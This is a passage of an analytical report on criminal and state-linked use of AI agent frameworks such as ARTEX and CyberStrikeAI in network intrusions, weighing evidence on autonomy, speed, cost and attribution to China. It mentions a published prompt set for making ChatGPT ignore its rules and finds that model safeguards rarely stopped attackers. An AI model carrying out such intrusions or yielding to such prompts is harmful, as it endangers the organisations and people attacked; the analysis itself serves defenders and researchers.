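Storm-3358 appears to be Microsoft's name for the attacker in South Korea. Arete, a company that helps organizations after cyberattacks, attributes the attacks on the country's financial institutions to Storm-3358 and says that both state-backed and financially motivated attackers have started using ARTEX. If CrowdStrike is right about the 26-year-old and that person worked alone, Storm-3358 would be one person rather than a group.

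North Korean groups also use ARTEX, which makes it even less useful as a clue to an attacker's nationality. They have plenty of experience and their own tools, but they evidently found this free Chinese program worth adding.

Arete singles out two of the six groups for significant intrusions: Storm-0940 for the ConnectWise attack and its worldwide espionage, and Storm-3358 for the South Korean attacks. In its summary, Microsoft says only that all six used ARTEX to speed up their usual work. This does not show that every later break-in by Salt Typhoon involved ARTEX.

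Most users of ARTEX are unidentified. Arete was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might host it. When an attack comes from one of them, an investigator may know the tool, the date and the victim but not the attacker.

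## Where CyberStrikeAI came from, its other uses and its withdrawal

CyberStrikeAI is more than eight months older than ARTEX, and an attacker had it on a server in January 2026, half a year before ARTEX came out. By October it had over three times as many GitHub stars as the original ARTEX ever had, though it appears in far fewer of the publicly reported attacks.

### The developer and the ties to China

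A programmer in China who goes by Ed1s0nZ posted the first code for CyberStrikeAI on November 8, 2025, according to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. Team Cymru is a company that tracks attackers by watching traffic between internet addresses. Ed1s0nZ wrote the tool in Go, a programming language whose programs usually come as a single file that needs little else installed. This makes it easy for both consultants and criminals to set up a tool on a rented server.

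Like ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI connects a language model to existing security tools, more than 100 of them. The user describes a target in ordinary language and gets back a structured report on its weaknesses (Veloso, 2026, *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push*). Ed1s0nZ probably did have penetration testers in mind, because their clients pay for such reports and attackers have no use for them. The project's page told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test.

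Ed1s0nZ's other projects include a tool that adds invisible watermarks to documents and two that look for ways an ordinary user could gain administrator powers. The Hacker News (2026) also lists a ransomware program, which locks a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money, and a set of prompts meant to make ChatGPT ignore its rules. The last two are harder to explain as defensive work, but researchers do publish such things for study, and Ed1s0nZ has said that everything on the account is for research and learning.

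Team Cymru believes that the developer has "some ties to the Chinese government", and gives two main pieces of evidence. In December 2025, Ed1s0nZ posted CyberStrikeAI to Starlink, a project run by a research team at the Chinese security company Knownsec. Research based partly on a leak of more than 12,000 internal documents describes Knownsec as a contractor for China's military and its Ministry of State Security. In January 2026, Ed1s0nZ's GitHub profile was updated to list an award from the 2024 reward program of CNNVD, a national database of software flaws that the same ministry oversees. Ed1s0nZ later removed the mention.

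The contacts are real but show little. Programmers post their tools in places like Starlink to find users, and nothing published suggests that Knownsec asked for CyberStrikeAI or paid for it. The award is for work in 2024, before the tool existed, but it suggests that Ed1s0nZ reported flaws to a database under the ministry, so the ministry could learn of them before the public did.

Team Cymru first writes that Ed1s0nZ "potentially" removed the award to cover up the tie, but by the end of the article it drops the "potentially" and says the removal points to "an active effort". Foreigners were starting to notice the tool and would draw conclusions from the award, so Ed1s0nZ may well have wanted to hide it. But that doesn't show that Ed1s0nZ had anything else to hide.

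Team Cymru also infers from these contacts a high likelihood that Chinese state hackers may use CyberStrikeAI. The prediction is reasonable, but the contacts add little support for it, because state hackers can download a free tool without knowing its author.

### The FortiGate attacks

Team Cymru came across CyberStrikeAI while following up on an Amazon report about attacks on FortiGate firewalls. A firewall controls what traffic passes between an organization's network and the internet. Many FortiGate devices also let employees connect from home, so an attacker who controls one has a way into the network.

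*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how one attacker, or a very small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. AWS published the report on February 20, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026). The attacker spoke Russian, was probably after money and had no known link to any government.

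The attacker got in through administrators' login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code on a phone. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in the devices. Over 39 days, 600 devices is about 15 a day, which an ordinary password-guessing program could manage without AI.

After that, the attacker relied more on AI, using at least two commercial models to write programs and plan how to get further into victims' networks. Once, the attacker gave a model a complete map of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the remaining machines. The attacker stole the full database of login details from several organizations. But Amazon found that the attacker failed at almost anything beyond the simplest methods. When a network was well defended, or differed from what the plan assumed, the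 attacker usually looked for an easier victim.

Amazon published two internet addresses that the attacker had used. Team Cymru's scanning records show that the server at one of these addresses identified itself as running CyberStrikeAI, and the company's traffic records show the server communicating with FortiGate devices. Team Cymru last saw the tool there on January 30, in the middle of the campaign.

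The evidence shows only that CyberStrikeAI was running on a server that took part in the attacks, although The Hacker News reported in March that the attacker had used it to carry them out. Amazon had the attacker's plans, notes and source code, which the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server. Its report names several other free tools but doesn't mention CyberStrikeAI.

The attacker's method, as Amazon describes it, also doesn't look much like an agent's. The attacker got a plan from a model, tried to follow it and got stuck when something didn't match. An agent in a loop would have received the error message and tried something else. Perhaps the attacker tried CyberStrikeAI for a few days and gave up on it, which would explain why Team Cymru stopped seeing it almost three weeks before the campaign ended. Or the attacker may have closed the console to outsiders, in which case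 a scan would no longer find it.

Either way, a Russian speaker had picked up the tool less than three months after its release. Most early users were probably closer to its author. Between January 20 and February 26, Team Cymru saw CyberStrikeAI on 21 servers, including nine in China, six in Singapore and one in Hong Kong. The company expected use to grow quickly. In October, ThreatBook, the tool's new owner, said people had deployed it on more than 2,300 networks, though Veloso does not say how ThreatBook counted them.

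### The internet provider

Microsoft published a better-documented case on December 1. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider. The attackers got in through a web application that the provider ran on a Linux server.

The attackers were querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The records contained subscribers' names, addresses, telephone numbers, connection locations and equipment identifiers. The attackers also placed web shells on three neighboring servers within 13 minutes.

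The figures cover only the recovered commands. The attackers first had to find the application and its weakness, and some early commands may have left no trace, so the whole attack took longer, possibly by days.

The attackers also started from a very good position, because the first machine they controlled at the internet provider could already reach the data they wanted. An application that works with subscribers' accounts needs a login for the database that holds them, and anyone who takes over the application can use that login. In Kaspersky's case, the agent first had to find a route to an administrator's account. Microsoft notes that the attackers at the internet provider concentrated on the parts of the application that handle the database and did not survey the whole machine, so they seem to have known what they were after.

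The attackers' responses to failures are more informative than the seven minutes. When a database login failed, they tried a different account or service. One of their small programs failed on stray spaces and capital letters in a list, so they fixed it and continued. They tested another program on a made-up reply before using it on the provider's equipment. When the servers they had taken over could not connect directly to the outside, they set up a different route within minutes.

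Each of these corrections is routine for a good programmer. Making many of them in quick succession is harder while also copying data, spreading to more servers and setting up connections, as the attackers were doing at the provider. Several people working together could also have done this. But if CyberStrikeAI did the work, this is the clearest published example of the tool working as intended, since Kaspersky's agent was idle for days between tasks and the FortiGate attacker gave up at the first obstacle.

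Microsoft connects the attack with CyberStrikeAI because the compromised machines communicated with an address where the tool's console was running. This ties the operation to a server that the attackers controlled, but Microsoft says it "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the operator and the AI divided the work. In Microsoft's view, AI sped up the cycle of failing and trying again, but the evidence does not establish that the attack was fully autonomous, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). Microsoft has not attributed the attack to any group it tracks.

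A person most likely chose the provider and asked for subscriber data, and agents did most of the rest. A record that would prove this may well be on the attackers' server. According to its own description, CyberStrikeAI has a workspace where the user can audit and replay what the agents did, a feature for testers who must account for their work to a client. But nobody has reported finding this server's files exposed, as Vapor Panda's were.

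Microsoft saw similar habits in seven other intrusions, where the attackers labeled tasks and wrote commands in much the same style and quickly corrected what failed. The victims were a government organization, a retailer, a telecommunications and payments provider, a national rail operator, a business school, a university and a web hosting company.

ThreatRoundup reports that Microsoft cannot tie the seven to one operator or campaign, or confirm that the attackers used CyberStrikeAI. When a model writes the commands, a similar style is weak evidence of the same author, because unrelated people using the same model or framework will get similar output. The rising task numbers that McCarthy and Ramati found in another campaign were stronger evidence.

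### The switch to a renamed ARTEX

In the month before Microsoft's report, the attackers replaced the CyberStrikeAI console on their server with a modified version of ARTEX renamed Hounded. CyberStrikeAI was probably still officially available on GitHub then, because its owner did not remove it until November 26. ARTEX's author, by contrast, had already withdrawn that tool, but this evidently did not deter the attackers.

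The switch suggests that an operator can replace one framework with another fairly easily. The web shells on the provider's servers presumably still worked, since they do not depend on which framework sends the commands. The main loss would be the old framework's notes on what it had tried and found, which a new framework may not be able to read. An operator would therefore prefer to finish with one victim before switching frameworks.

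This is only one case, and nobody outside the group knows why the attackers switched or whether Hounded worked as well for them. They may have wanted a feature of ARTEX or been curious about a tool that was in the news. The server could even have changed hands, although Microsoft treats the attackers as the same before and after the switch.

The switch is a problem for investigators who sort attacks by tool. Someone tracking this operator as a CyberStrikeAI user would have lost track of them in November, and someone who first saw the server afterwards might have grouped it with the ARTEX attacks. Microsoft warns that Hounded alone does not link the operation to other ARTEX activity.

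### ThreatBook's purchase and withdrawal

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company founded in 2015, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. Its chief executive, Xue Feng, argued that criminals and spies should not be the only ones with such capabilities, and that defenders needed them in order to think like attackers. According to Veloso, the company said it would keep the free version available and add controls against misuse. It also planned a paid edition that would run inside the customer's own network, keep a full record and let the customer control what each agent was allowed to do.

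The controls promised for the free version would have been hard to enforce, because users could have removed them or kept using an older version.

On November 26, about eight weeks after the purchase became public, ThreatBook announced that it was discontinuing the free version immediately and had permanently removed it from GitHub and similar sites. The company cited misuse, saying it had seen attackers worldwide increasingly use AI penetration testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI, to attack at a speed and scale that were unimaginable until recently.

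However, Team Cymru's findings about the misuse were in the news in March, half a year before ThreatBook bought the tool, and a security company considering the purchase would almost certainly have seen them. The publicity had become much worse by November. Kaspersky had described the attacks on educational institutions, and The Hacker News reports that Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies issued warnings naming CyberStrikeAI in the same week that ThreatBook withdrew it. Because ThreatBook sells protection against hackers, it had an obvious interest in avoiding a reputation for supplying them.

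ThreatBook also had a commercial reason to withdraw the free version, which would have competed with the closed edition that replaces it. The closed edition has more features and is available only to enterprises that ThreatBook has verified, as part of a product called RedAgents. The stated reason may still be true, and verifying customers is a safeguard that a public download cannot offer.

As with ARTEX, copies survived the withdrawal. An October 10 archive of the GitHub page shows more than 1,300 forks, and The Hacker News found independent forks still online on November 30. ThreatBook tells users to question whether such copies are safe. It sells the official edition and so benefits from the warning, but the warning is also sound, given the backdoor that someone hid in a popular package of ARTEX.

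CyberStrikeAI had been public for more than a year by then, so most people who wanted a copy had had plenty of time to get one. Those copies will gradually become outdated as models and security software change, unless someone else maintains them, as several people now do with ARTEX.

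## What the AI agents did and what the people did

Investigators found the attacker's own files in two ARTEX cases, Vapor Panda's campaign and the thefts from South Korean banks, and in both the files show a person giving orders. The Dutch institute DIVD, which could study only its own machines, concluded that an agent had acted alone. The attacks may have differed less than this suggests, because orders to an agent leave no trace on the victim's machines.

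### Four questions about each case

An attack can be autonomous in some respects and not in others. For example, a person may choose which ministry to attack, and the agent may then choose every command. The table therefore shows separately who chose the target, who gained access, who chose the next step and who dealt with failures.

| Case | Chose the target | Got in | Chose the next step | Stepped in after a failure |
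|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | operator | agents, sometimes with files from the operator | agents, with orders at decision points | mostly agents |
| Educational institutions | operators | people, by hand | agent, toward goals that people set | unknown |
| South Korean banks | operator | mainly ARTEX | probably ARTEX | unknown |
| Dutch institute | unknown | agent | agent | agent, if it acted alone |
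| ConnectWise customers | operators | agents, with stolen access | probably agents | unknown |
| Internet provider | unknown | unknown | probably agents | probably agents |

Nothing published about these cases shows an agent choosing its own victim. People's role in the break-ins varied widely. The attackers Kaspersky described broke in by hand and started using an agent two weeks later, whereas Vapor Panda used agents to break in.

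The last column matters most for how many attacks one person can run, but it has the most gaps. An operator with 200 targets could not keep up if they had to decide what to do after every failed login. According to Bot Mutiny, Vapor Panda's agents tried several routes at once and switched when one failed, so they seem to have handled ordinary failures themselves. The agent in Kaspersky's case did nothing for days after mapping the network, and if it was waiting for its operator, the operator slowed the attack.

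People can also choose targets more or less deliberately. Vapor Panda's operator put 19 American organizations into one job and seems to have picked them on purpose. Someone who gives an agent the addresses of thousands of computers running the same program is choosing them for a shared weakness, and may not know who the victims are.

### The messages labeled "human instruction"

The transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered from Vapor Panda's controller mark the operator's messages in Chinese as "human instruction". These messages appear where the work could have gone in more than one direction. In the three examples Trent lists, the operator told the agents to write a web shell, extract domain administrators' passwords, and find out which machines had security software.

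In these orders, the operator set a goal and left the method to the agents. It is a little odd that the operator had to ask for the administrators' passwords, since they are the usual target in a Windows network and a good agent should have sought them unprompted. Perhaps the agents were working on something less useful, or the operator was impatient.

The interest in security software is easier to explain. An agent whose only goal is to reach a database may well take a route that is easy to detect. If CrowdStrike notices, the operator loses a server and perhaps months of access, so the operator has more reason than the agent to consider the risk.

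In the Greek intrusion, the operator also supplied the mail-server file from 2022 and a key from a later leak. The agents could not have found these on the victim's network before they got in. They did the technical work of using the old keys to gain access, but somebody had to have the file and think of trying it.

CrowdStrike has not published the number of these messages. The transcripts also don't show anything the operator did outside ARTEX, such as drawing up the list of targets or reading the stolen mail.

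### The Dutch claim of an agent acting alone

DIVD attributed the attack on its network to an autonomous AI agent. Bot Mutiny, citing BleepingComputer's account of what DIVD said, reports that the agent went from initial access to full control of the server in 12 minutes and made more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts. In its November reconstruction, DIVD counted 990 scripts, so the higher figure was probably preliminary or included something else, such as several versions of the same script.

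The claim is plausible for the individual commands. The agent kept up its pace for about 26 hours, which left a person little time to approve each step, and few people could have worked that long without a break.

DIVD can reasonably say that nobody was typing the commands, but it can't rule out that somebody was giving orders every few hours, because those orders could not appear in its own logs. A foreign ministry with only its own logs might also have thought that Vapor Panda's agents were acting alone.

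The attacker may have chosen DIVD deliberately because it holds information about unfixed flaws. Or the attacker may have known of two flaws in the helpdesk program Zammad and sent agents to every Zammad server they could find, including DIVD's.

### What 1,500 commands an hour measures

Adam Meyers gave Kapko rates of up to 40 commands an hour by hand and more than 1,500 with ARTEX, which is about 37 times as many. The Thai newspaper article *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (bangkokbiznews, 2026) says in its summary that the AI was over 37 times faster than humans. That is true of issuing commands, but it doesn't mean that an attack finished 37 times sooner.

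A command is a single instruction to a machine, whether it lists the files in a folder or starts a program that tries a million passwords. An agent's measured speed therefore depends heavily on the unit counted. In the Dutch case, the agent wrote 990 scripts in about 26 hours, or 38 an hour, which is close to the human rate in CrowdStrike's comparison. If the 450,000 requests cover the same period, it also made about 17,000 requests an hour.

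Kapko's article also mentions requests "as often as every 10 seconds". bangkokbiznews equates this with 1,500 commands an hour, but one request every ten seconds is only 360 an hour. Both figures can be right if each request to the model led to about four commands, or if several agents were working at once.

It also isn't clear whether 1,500 commands an hour is the rate at one victim or the controller's total. If it is the total, and the agents spread their work evenly over 200 targets, each target got about seven or eight commands an hour, fewer than a person working on one network would run. If the agents worked on 20 targets at a time, each would get 75 an hour, nearly twice the human rate. On this interpretation, most of the gain comes from attacking many organizations at once.

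The ratio understates the gain in one respect, because it compares an hour of the agent's work with an hour of a person's. It leaves out the hours the agent can work through the night after the person goes home.

Elapsed times are more informative than command rates when measured from a clear starting point to something the attackers wanted. In several attacks, Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organization. The attackers at the internet provider were querying subscriber records seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered. In the case Kaspersky reported, the attackers captured the administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent.

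These times range from minutes to days. They depended far more on how much access the attackers had at the start, and on whether anyone was there to give the next order, than on how fast the agents worked.

In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), Meyers describes agents that carry out full intrusions in minutes. Criminal groups in 2025 already took an average of only 29 minutes to get from the first machine to another, so defenders needed to react within half an hour even before attackers used agents.

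The best measure of what agents add would be the operator's working hours per organization compromised, but nobody has published that figure. Vapor Panda got into somewhere between nine and 140 organizations in 11 days, or about one to 13 a day, but the number of people behind the campaign is unknown. The Russian-speaking attacker on FortiGate firewalls compromised about 15 devices a day by trying weak passwords. That is more per day than even the high estimate for Vapor Panda, though a foreign ministry is usually a harder target than a firewall with a weak password.

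### What 1.4 billion tokens cost

In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens, or roughly a billion words. Most of that was probably the same record, resent at every step. If the record averaged 100,000 tokens, 14,000 steps would account for the total.

DeepSeek charges much less for input that repeats the beginning of a recent request, because it can reuse some of the earlier computation. At the end of 2025, its list price was 28 cents per million input tokens, or 2.8 cents per million for repeated input. At those prices, 1.4 billion input tokens would cost $392 with no discount and $39 if the discount applied to all of them. If nine-tenths of the input was repeated, which seems reasonable for an agent, the total would be about $75.

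DeepSeek has released newer models since then, and the group may have paid a different price in October 2026. Each cent per million tokens adds $14 to the bill, so without any discount, the planning would cost more than $1,000 only if the price were above 70 cents.

The figure also leaves out the worker agents and all output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Even if these tripled the bill, the total at the 2025 prices would be under $1,200, which is cheap compared with paying a skilled intruder for several weeks.

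CrowdStrike, quoted by The Hacker News, infers "far higher consumption across the operation as a whole". If all 200 targets had taken as much planning as this one, the planning would have cost about $15,000 if nine-tenths of the input was discounted, or $78,000 with no discount, both small sums for an intelligence service. The actual cost is probably lower, because many targets saw much less activity.

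CrowdStrike concluded, Geller reported, that the token budget is the main obstacle to running such attacks on a large scale. That conclusion makes more sense for expensive models than for cheap ones. At $5 per million tokens with no discount, planning the same intrusion would cost $7,000, and 200 of them would cost $1.4 million. Few lone criminals have that much to spend, which helps explain why so many attackers use DeepSeek's cheap models and why some steal other people's access keys.

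### Anthropic's case of November 2025

Anthropic described a similar division of labor in November 2025, a year before these attacks. It reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

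Resilience Media's *The Chinese GTG-1002 espionage campaign is an AI security wake-up call* adds that the AI worked for hours while people spent perhaps twenty minutes on review. If the AI worked for three hours, twenty minutes is a tenth of the total, so the two estimates are consistent.

The percentage is a poor measure of whose contribution mattered more. The people behind GTG-1002 chose the 30 organizations, and the campaign could have been entirely their idea even if AI did 90 percent of the work.

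Resilience Media also repeats a claim that the attackers processed thousands of requests per second. Anthropic first published that figure, which was hundreds of times too high, but soon corrected it to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Several security specialists were skeptical of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no technical traces, such as server addresses, that others could use to check it. Dan Tentler wondered why attackers could get so much out of models that often refuse other users' requests or make things up. Only a few of the 30 attacks had succeeded, and the attackers had mostly used ordinary free tools. Anthropic also had some interest in portraying its model as capable.

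Beaumont's complaint still stands, because outsiders can't check the 80 to 90 percent figure without the records. Tentler's is weaker now, because CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Microsoft have since described agents doing comparable work in real networks, and Talos found in a 2026 study that safeguards rarely stopped the attackers whose records it examined. This makes Anthropic's account more believable, but what agents can do in late 2026 doesn't prove that Claude did 90 percent of the work in 2025.

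### What attackers' own prompt logs show

Programs such as Claude Code log what the user types. Talos collected many logs that attackers had left behind. These logs record what the attackers asked for in their own words, which evidence from the victims' machines cannot show.

Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI helps. One user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android televisions, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic but understood little about programming. The model produced a basic tool, and the user then struggled to get it improved or repaired. In another case, a Portuguese-speaking tester had a model guess passwords for a website. It tried about 1.9 million, and none worked.

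A French-speaking operator did somewhat better with a program for stealing login details, most of it apparently written with AI. The files Talos recovered hold data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on the target list, about 0.6 percent. Talos rates this person as a middling operator and a weaker programmer, so the AI probably supplied much of the code but little judgment about what would work.

The best evidence in these studies for an unattended attack comes from Hephaestus, a framework for testing network security. It divides an attack among more than a dozen specialized agents, with 15 playbooks for the different stages, and runs from the first reconnaissance to lasting access without human action. Its operators broke into several organizations, mainly in Southeast Asia, over a period of months. Even so, people had directed much of the work in advance by writing the playbooks.

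CrowdStrike, by contrast, warned in October that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous within a year. Both views can be right, because AI agents may help beginners do more harm than before while still widening the gap between them and experts.

The logs cannot show which effect is larger. Skilled intruders got better results than beginners long before language models existed, and Talos could not watch the same people work without AI. The sample is also biased, because it includes only attackers careless enough to leave their logs where Talos could find them.

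### The argument that agents change the threat

With agents, attacking one more organization may cost a few hundred dollars and take little of an operator's attention. This makes it worthwhile to target organizations that didn't justify a week of a skilled person's work, and to try old keys and forgotten applications that human intruders had no time for.

The argument holds even if agents are no cleverer than people, no faster at attacking any one victim, and fail most of the time. If an attempt costs $75 and one in 20 succeeds, an operator still pays only $1,500 for each success.

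The number of attackers also seems to be growing. CrowdStrike told Kapko that attacks nearly tripled from September to October, and Nicole reports that the company had tracked 26 attackers using agents in a 30-day period before September. The number of defenders has not kept up. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) cites an NBC News report that some organizations were turned away when they sought emergency help after a break-in. Many ordinary break-ins at once can do more damage than the same number spread over a year, because victims who cannot find help stay compromised for longer. But it is unclear how much of the extra demand came from attacks that used AI.

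AI can also find new weaknesses. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that an autonomous system built by Unit 42 examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 flaws, 99.4 percent of them previously unreported. Unit 42 works for defenders, but attackers could build a similar system. It is unclear where DIVD's attacker got its two previously unknown flaws.

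In December, American officials tied ARTEX to breaches at the CIA and the FBI, according to a New York Times report relayed in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (YAC News, 2026) reports that some of the intrusions were unconfirmed. If they are confirmed, it will be harder to argue that agents succeed only against organizations that neglect their security, although a large agency can have neglected systems too.

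### The argument that little is new

Meyers also told Kapko that the attacks showed nothing new apart from their speed and scale. The weaknesses that CrowdStrike described in Vapor Panda's campaign had known remedies. A company that checked its login statements or replaced its old keys closed that route to both human attackers and AI agents. THE Journal's August roundup of research similarly found that stolen credentials, deceptive emails and badly configured systems remained among the main risks.

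Large automated attacks are also much older than AI agents. In May 2017, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, far more than the 200 targets in 11 days. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it needed no language model or operator to choose its next step.

Many of the recent attempts also failed. Microsoft says most of Storm-0940's did. Vapor Panda may have done much better. CrowdStrike has at least moderate confidence that the group got into about 70 percent of its targets, but it has confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine of them. People supplied the goals, the stolen files and the backdoor. Vapor Panda had been breaking into governments since 2021, and nobody knows how many of its October victims it would have reached with a few more people and no agents.

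Finally, the companies behind much of the evidence have reason to publish their most impressive figures, because a rate of 1,500 commands an hour attracts more attention than an agent that sat idle for three days.

### Where the two sides agree

Both sides agree on nearly all the facts, including that agents mostly use known techniques, that they let attackers try more things at more organizations, and that people still set the goals. Cornelißen says that attackers were already using agents but the scale is new, and that ARTEX probably helps them gain more footholds in less time rather than pursue a new mission.

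The disagreement is about whether more attacks of the same kind amount to a different threat. The change is modest for a well-run organization, because the old remedies still work, although there is less time to apply them. Across all organizations, the change is probably large, because many are not well run and the number of victims depends on how many of them attackers target.

The comparison with WannaCry is the weakest part of the argument that little is new. The worm did the same thing everywhere, so one security update protected a computer against it. No single update would have stopped Vapor Panda's agents, which got into a drug company through a faulty login check and into a Greek government body with keys from 2022. Earlier automated attacks could reach thousands of victims with one method, while human intruders could adapt to each victim but only handle a few at a time. Agents can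 apparently, to a fair extent, both reach many victims and adapt to each one.

How many intrusions one person can run depends on how often the agents need instructions. If an operator had to step in ten times during an intrusion, one person could supervise dozens at once, but if the agents needed an order every few minutes, a handful of intrusions would fill the operator's day. CrowdStrike could probably make a first estimate by counting the "human instruction" messages in the transcripts it already has.

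## How firmly the attacks are tied to China

CrowdStrike links the campaign to China partly because Vapor Panda's operator wrote to the agents in Chinese. News coverage often makes stronger claims than CrowdStrike did. The Hacker News begins its article on the campaign with "Chinese state-sponsored threat actors". Greig's article on the ConnectWise attack has "Chinese state hacker" in its headline but "government-aligned" in its text.

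### Four claims that headlines merge

A headline about Chinese hackers can mean that someone in China made the tool, that the operator speaks Chinese, that the group has links to China, or that the Chinese government directed the attack. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. For example, a Russian speaker had CyberStrikeAI on a server in January, and millions of people in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia speak Chinese.

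It is especially hard to show that the Chinese government ordered an attack, even when the hackers are linked to China. American prosecutors said in 2025 that i-Soon, a hacking company in Shanghai, broke into some victims' systems at the request of Chinese ministries and into others on its own initiative, hoping to sell the ministries the data. Both kinds of break-in could leave the same traces on a victim's machine.

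| Report | Company's wording | Strongest claim about China |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky on the educational institutions | "Chinese-speaking", no group named | the operators' language |
| CrowdStrike on the South Korean banks | "unknown threat actor" | the attacker's language, with moderate confidence |
| CrowdStrike on Vapor Panda | "China-nexus" | the group has links to China |
| Microsoft on Storm-0940 | aligned with the Chinese state | the group has links to the state |

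None of the four says that the Chinese government ordered an attack. Microsoft comes closest with the word "aligned", but a group can be aligned with a government without being paid by it.

The Hacker News had some reason to write "state-sponsored". It quotes CrowdStrike's description of Vapor Panda as a "targeted intrusion adversary", a term the company uses for groups that spy, not ordinary criminals. Most groups that spend years breaking into foreign ministries probably work for a government. But it is still an inference that this group does, and the article doesn't present it as one.

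### The evidence on Vapor Panda

The recovered transcripts are the most direct evidence of the operator's language. Trent quotes one order in the original Chinese, written in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The order refers to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor by a word that Trent describes as slang among mainland red teams. But the word is just the usual Chinese for "falcon", so a translation program could easily have chosen it.

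The Chinese label "human instruction" is weaker still. ARTEX is Chinese software and may add the label automatically, whatever language the operator uses.

Such orders would be easy to fake, since anyone can now have a language model write fluent Chinese. Hackers have planted false clues before, including in the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained code meant to point to North Korea, and the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. But to plant a false clue this way, Vapor Panda's operator would have had to expect somebody to read the transcripts. The controller exposed them only now and then, which looks more like carelessness than deception. An operator more comfortable in another language would also have had little reason to give routine orders in Chinese.

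The messages carry timestamps in China Standard Time, according to Bot Mutiny. Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and Western Australia keep the same time. A server's owner can also change its time zone in seconds, and the setting may have come with the software. The hours when the operator wrote would be better evidence. If the orders stopped every night in Beijing for 11 days, someone faking that pattern would have had to keep to it the whole time.

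The BLOODALCHEMY backdoor is the hardest of these clues to fake. Unlike ARTEX, it is not freely available to download, and an outsider who recovered a copy from a victim's machine would still have to get it working with a different server. Groups that already cooperate could share it much more easily, and several groups linked to China have used ShadowPad, from which BLOODALCHEMY derives. The backdoor is therefore better evidence of a link to China than of which group was responsible.

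Linking a campaign to a known group also depends on earlier investigators having been right about that group. Greig (2026), in *China's 'SilkParasite' espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*, describes how the security company Bitdefender tied a different campaign to China using links between at least one of the malicious programs and another China-based group, and internet addresses belonging to Chinese telecom companies. This is a normal way to work, but a mistake about the older group would carry over to the newer one.

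The choice of targets is hard to fake, since the attackers have to attack them. But many governments would like to read a foreign ministry's mail, so the target list does little to distinguish China from other suspects.

CrowdStrike evidently does not name a group just because an attacker uses ARTEX and leaves instructions in Chinese. The attacker in its earlier report on South Korea did both, like Vapor Panda, but CrowdStrike called it an "unknown threat actor" in the title. The company had more evidence for naming Vapor Panda, most likely the backdoor, and perhaps unpublished evidence such as servers it recognized from earlier campaigns.

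Vapor Panda is therefore very likely linked to China. The group also plausibly works for the Chinese state, because stolen diplomatic mail has few other buyers. But the published transcript excerpts, which include an operator's orders to AI agents, contain no orders from an official to that operator.

### The evidence on the education campaign

Zorz lists three clues in Kaspersky's case: Chinese-language comments in the attackers' scripts, the use of a Chinese web service, and controller restarts that mostly happened during business hours.

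Investigators have long used code comments, the notes programmers write for human readers, as a clue to who wrote the code, because people tend to write them in their own language. AI agents make this clue less reliable. A model often writes comments in the language of its instructions, and the instructions built into CyberStrikeAI, a Chinese programmer's tool, may well be in Chinese. A Brazilian operator using it could then leave Chinese comments on a victim's network without being able to read them.

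The comments would be stronger evidence if they were in scripts from the first day, when the attackers were working by hand, but Zorz does not say which scripts contained them.

The web service shows a tester whether a remote machine has tried to look up a particular internet address. Anyone in any country can use it. Someone who doesn't read Chinese would probably choose a different service, but the agent may have chosen this one. If so, the choice of service and the comments could both come from the agent, and together they would be little stronger evidence of a link to China than either alone.

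The restarts are better evidence of where the operators live, because a person probably had to be present for them. An attacker in São Paulo imitating Beijing office hours would have to work from about ten at night until six in the morning. Few people would do that for weeks to mislead a possible investigation, though they could use a timer to trigger the restarts. Even a perfect match with Beijing office hours would fit Manila or Perth equally well, because they keep the same time.

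"Chinese-speaking" is about as much as these clues support, and it is probably correct. Kaspersky also uses the term for groups it knows more about. *Chinese-speaking hackers spied on dozens of organizations in Russia and Belarus* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company applied it in December to CoughingDown, a group it tracks by name. So the term alone doesn't show that Kaspersky's evidence is thin. Its decision not to name a group in the education case is more informative about the strength of its evidence.

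### Silent Lynx: a Chinese model in other hands

A hacker's choice of tools could badly mislead an investigator, as a case from November shows. CloudSEK, a security company in Singapore, found an open server belonging to Silent Lynx, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* that the operator used Hermes, an open-source agent, mainly with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The operator gave the agent orders in Russian, some through Telegram.

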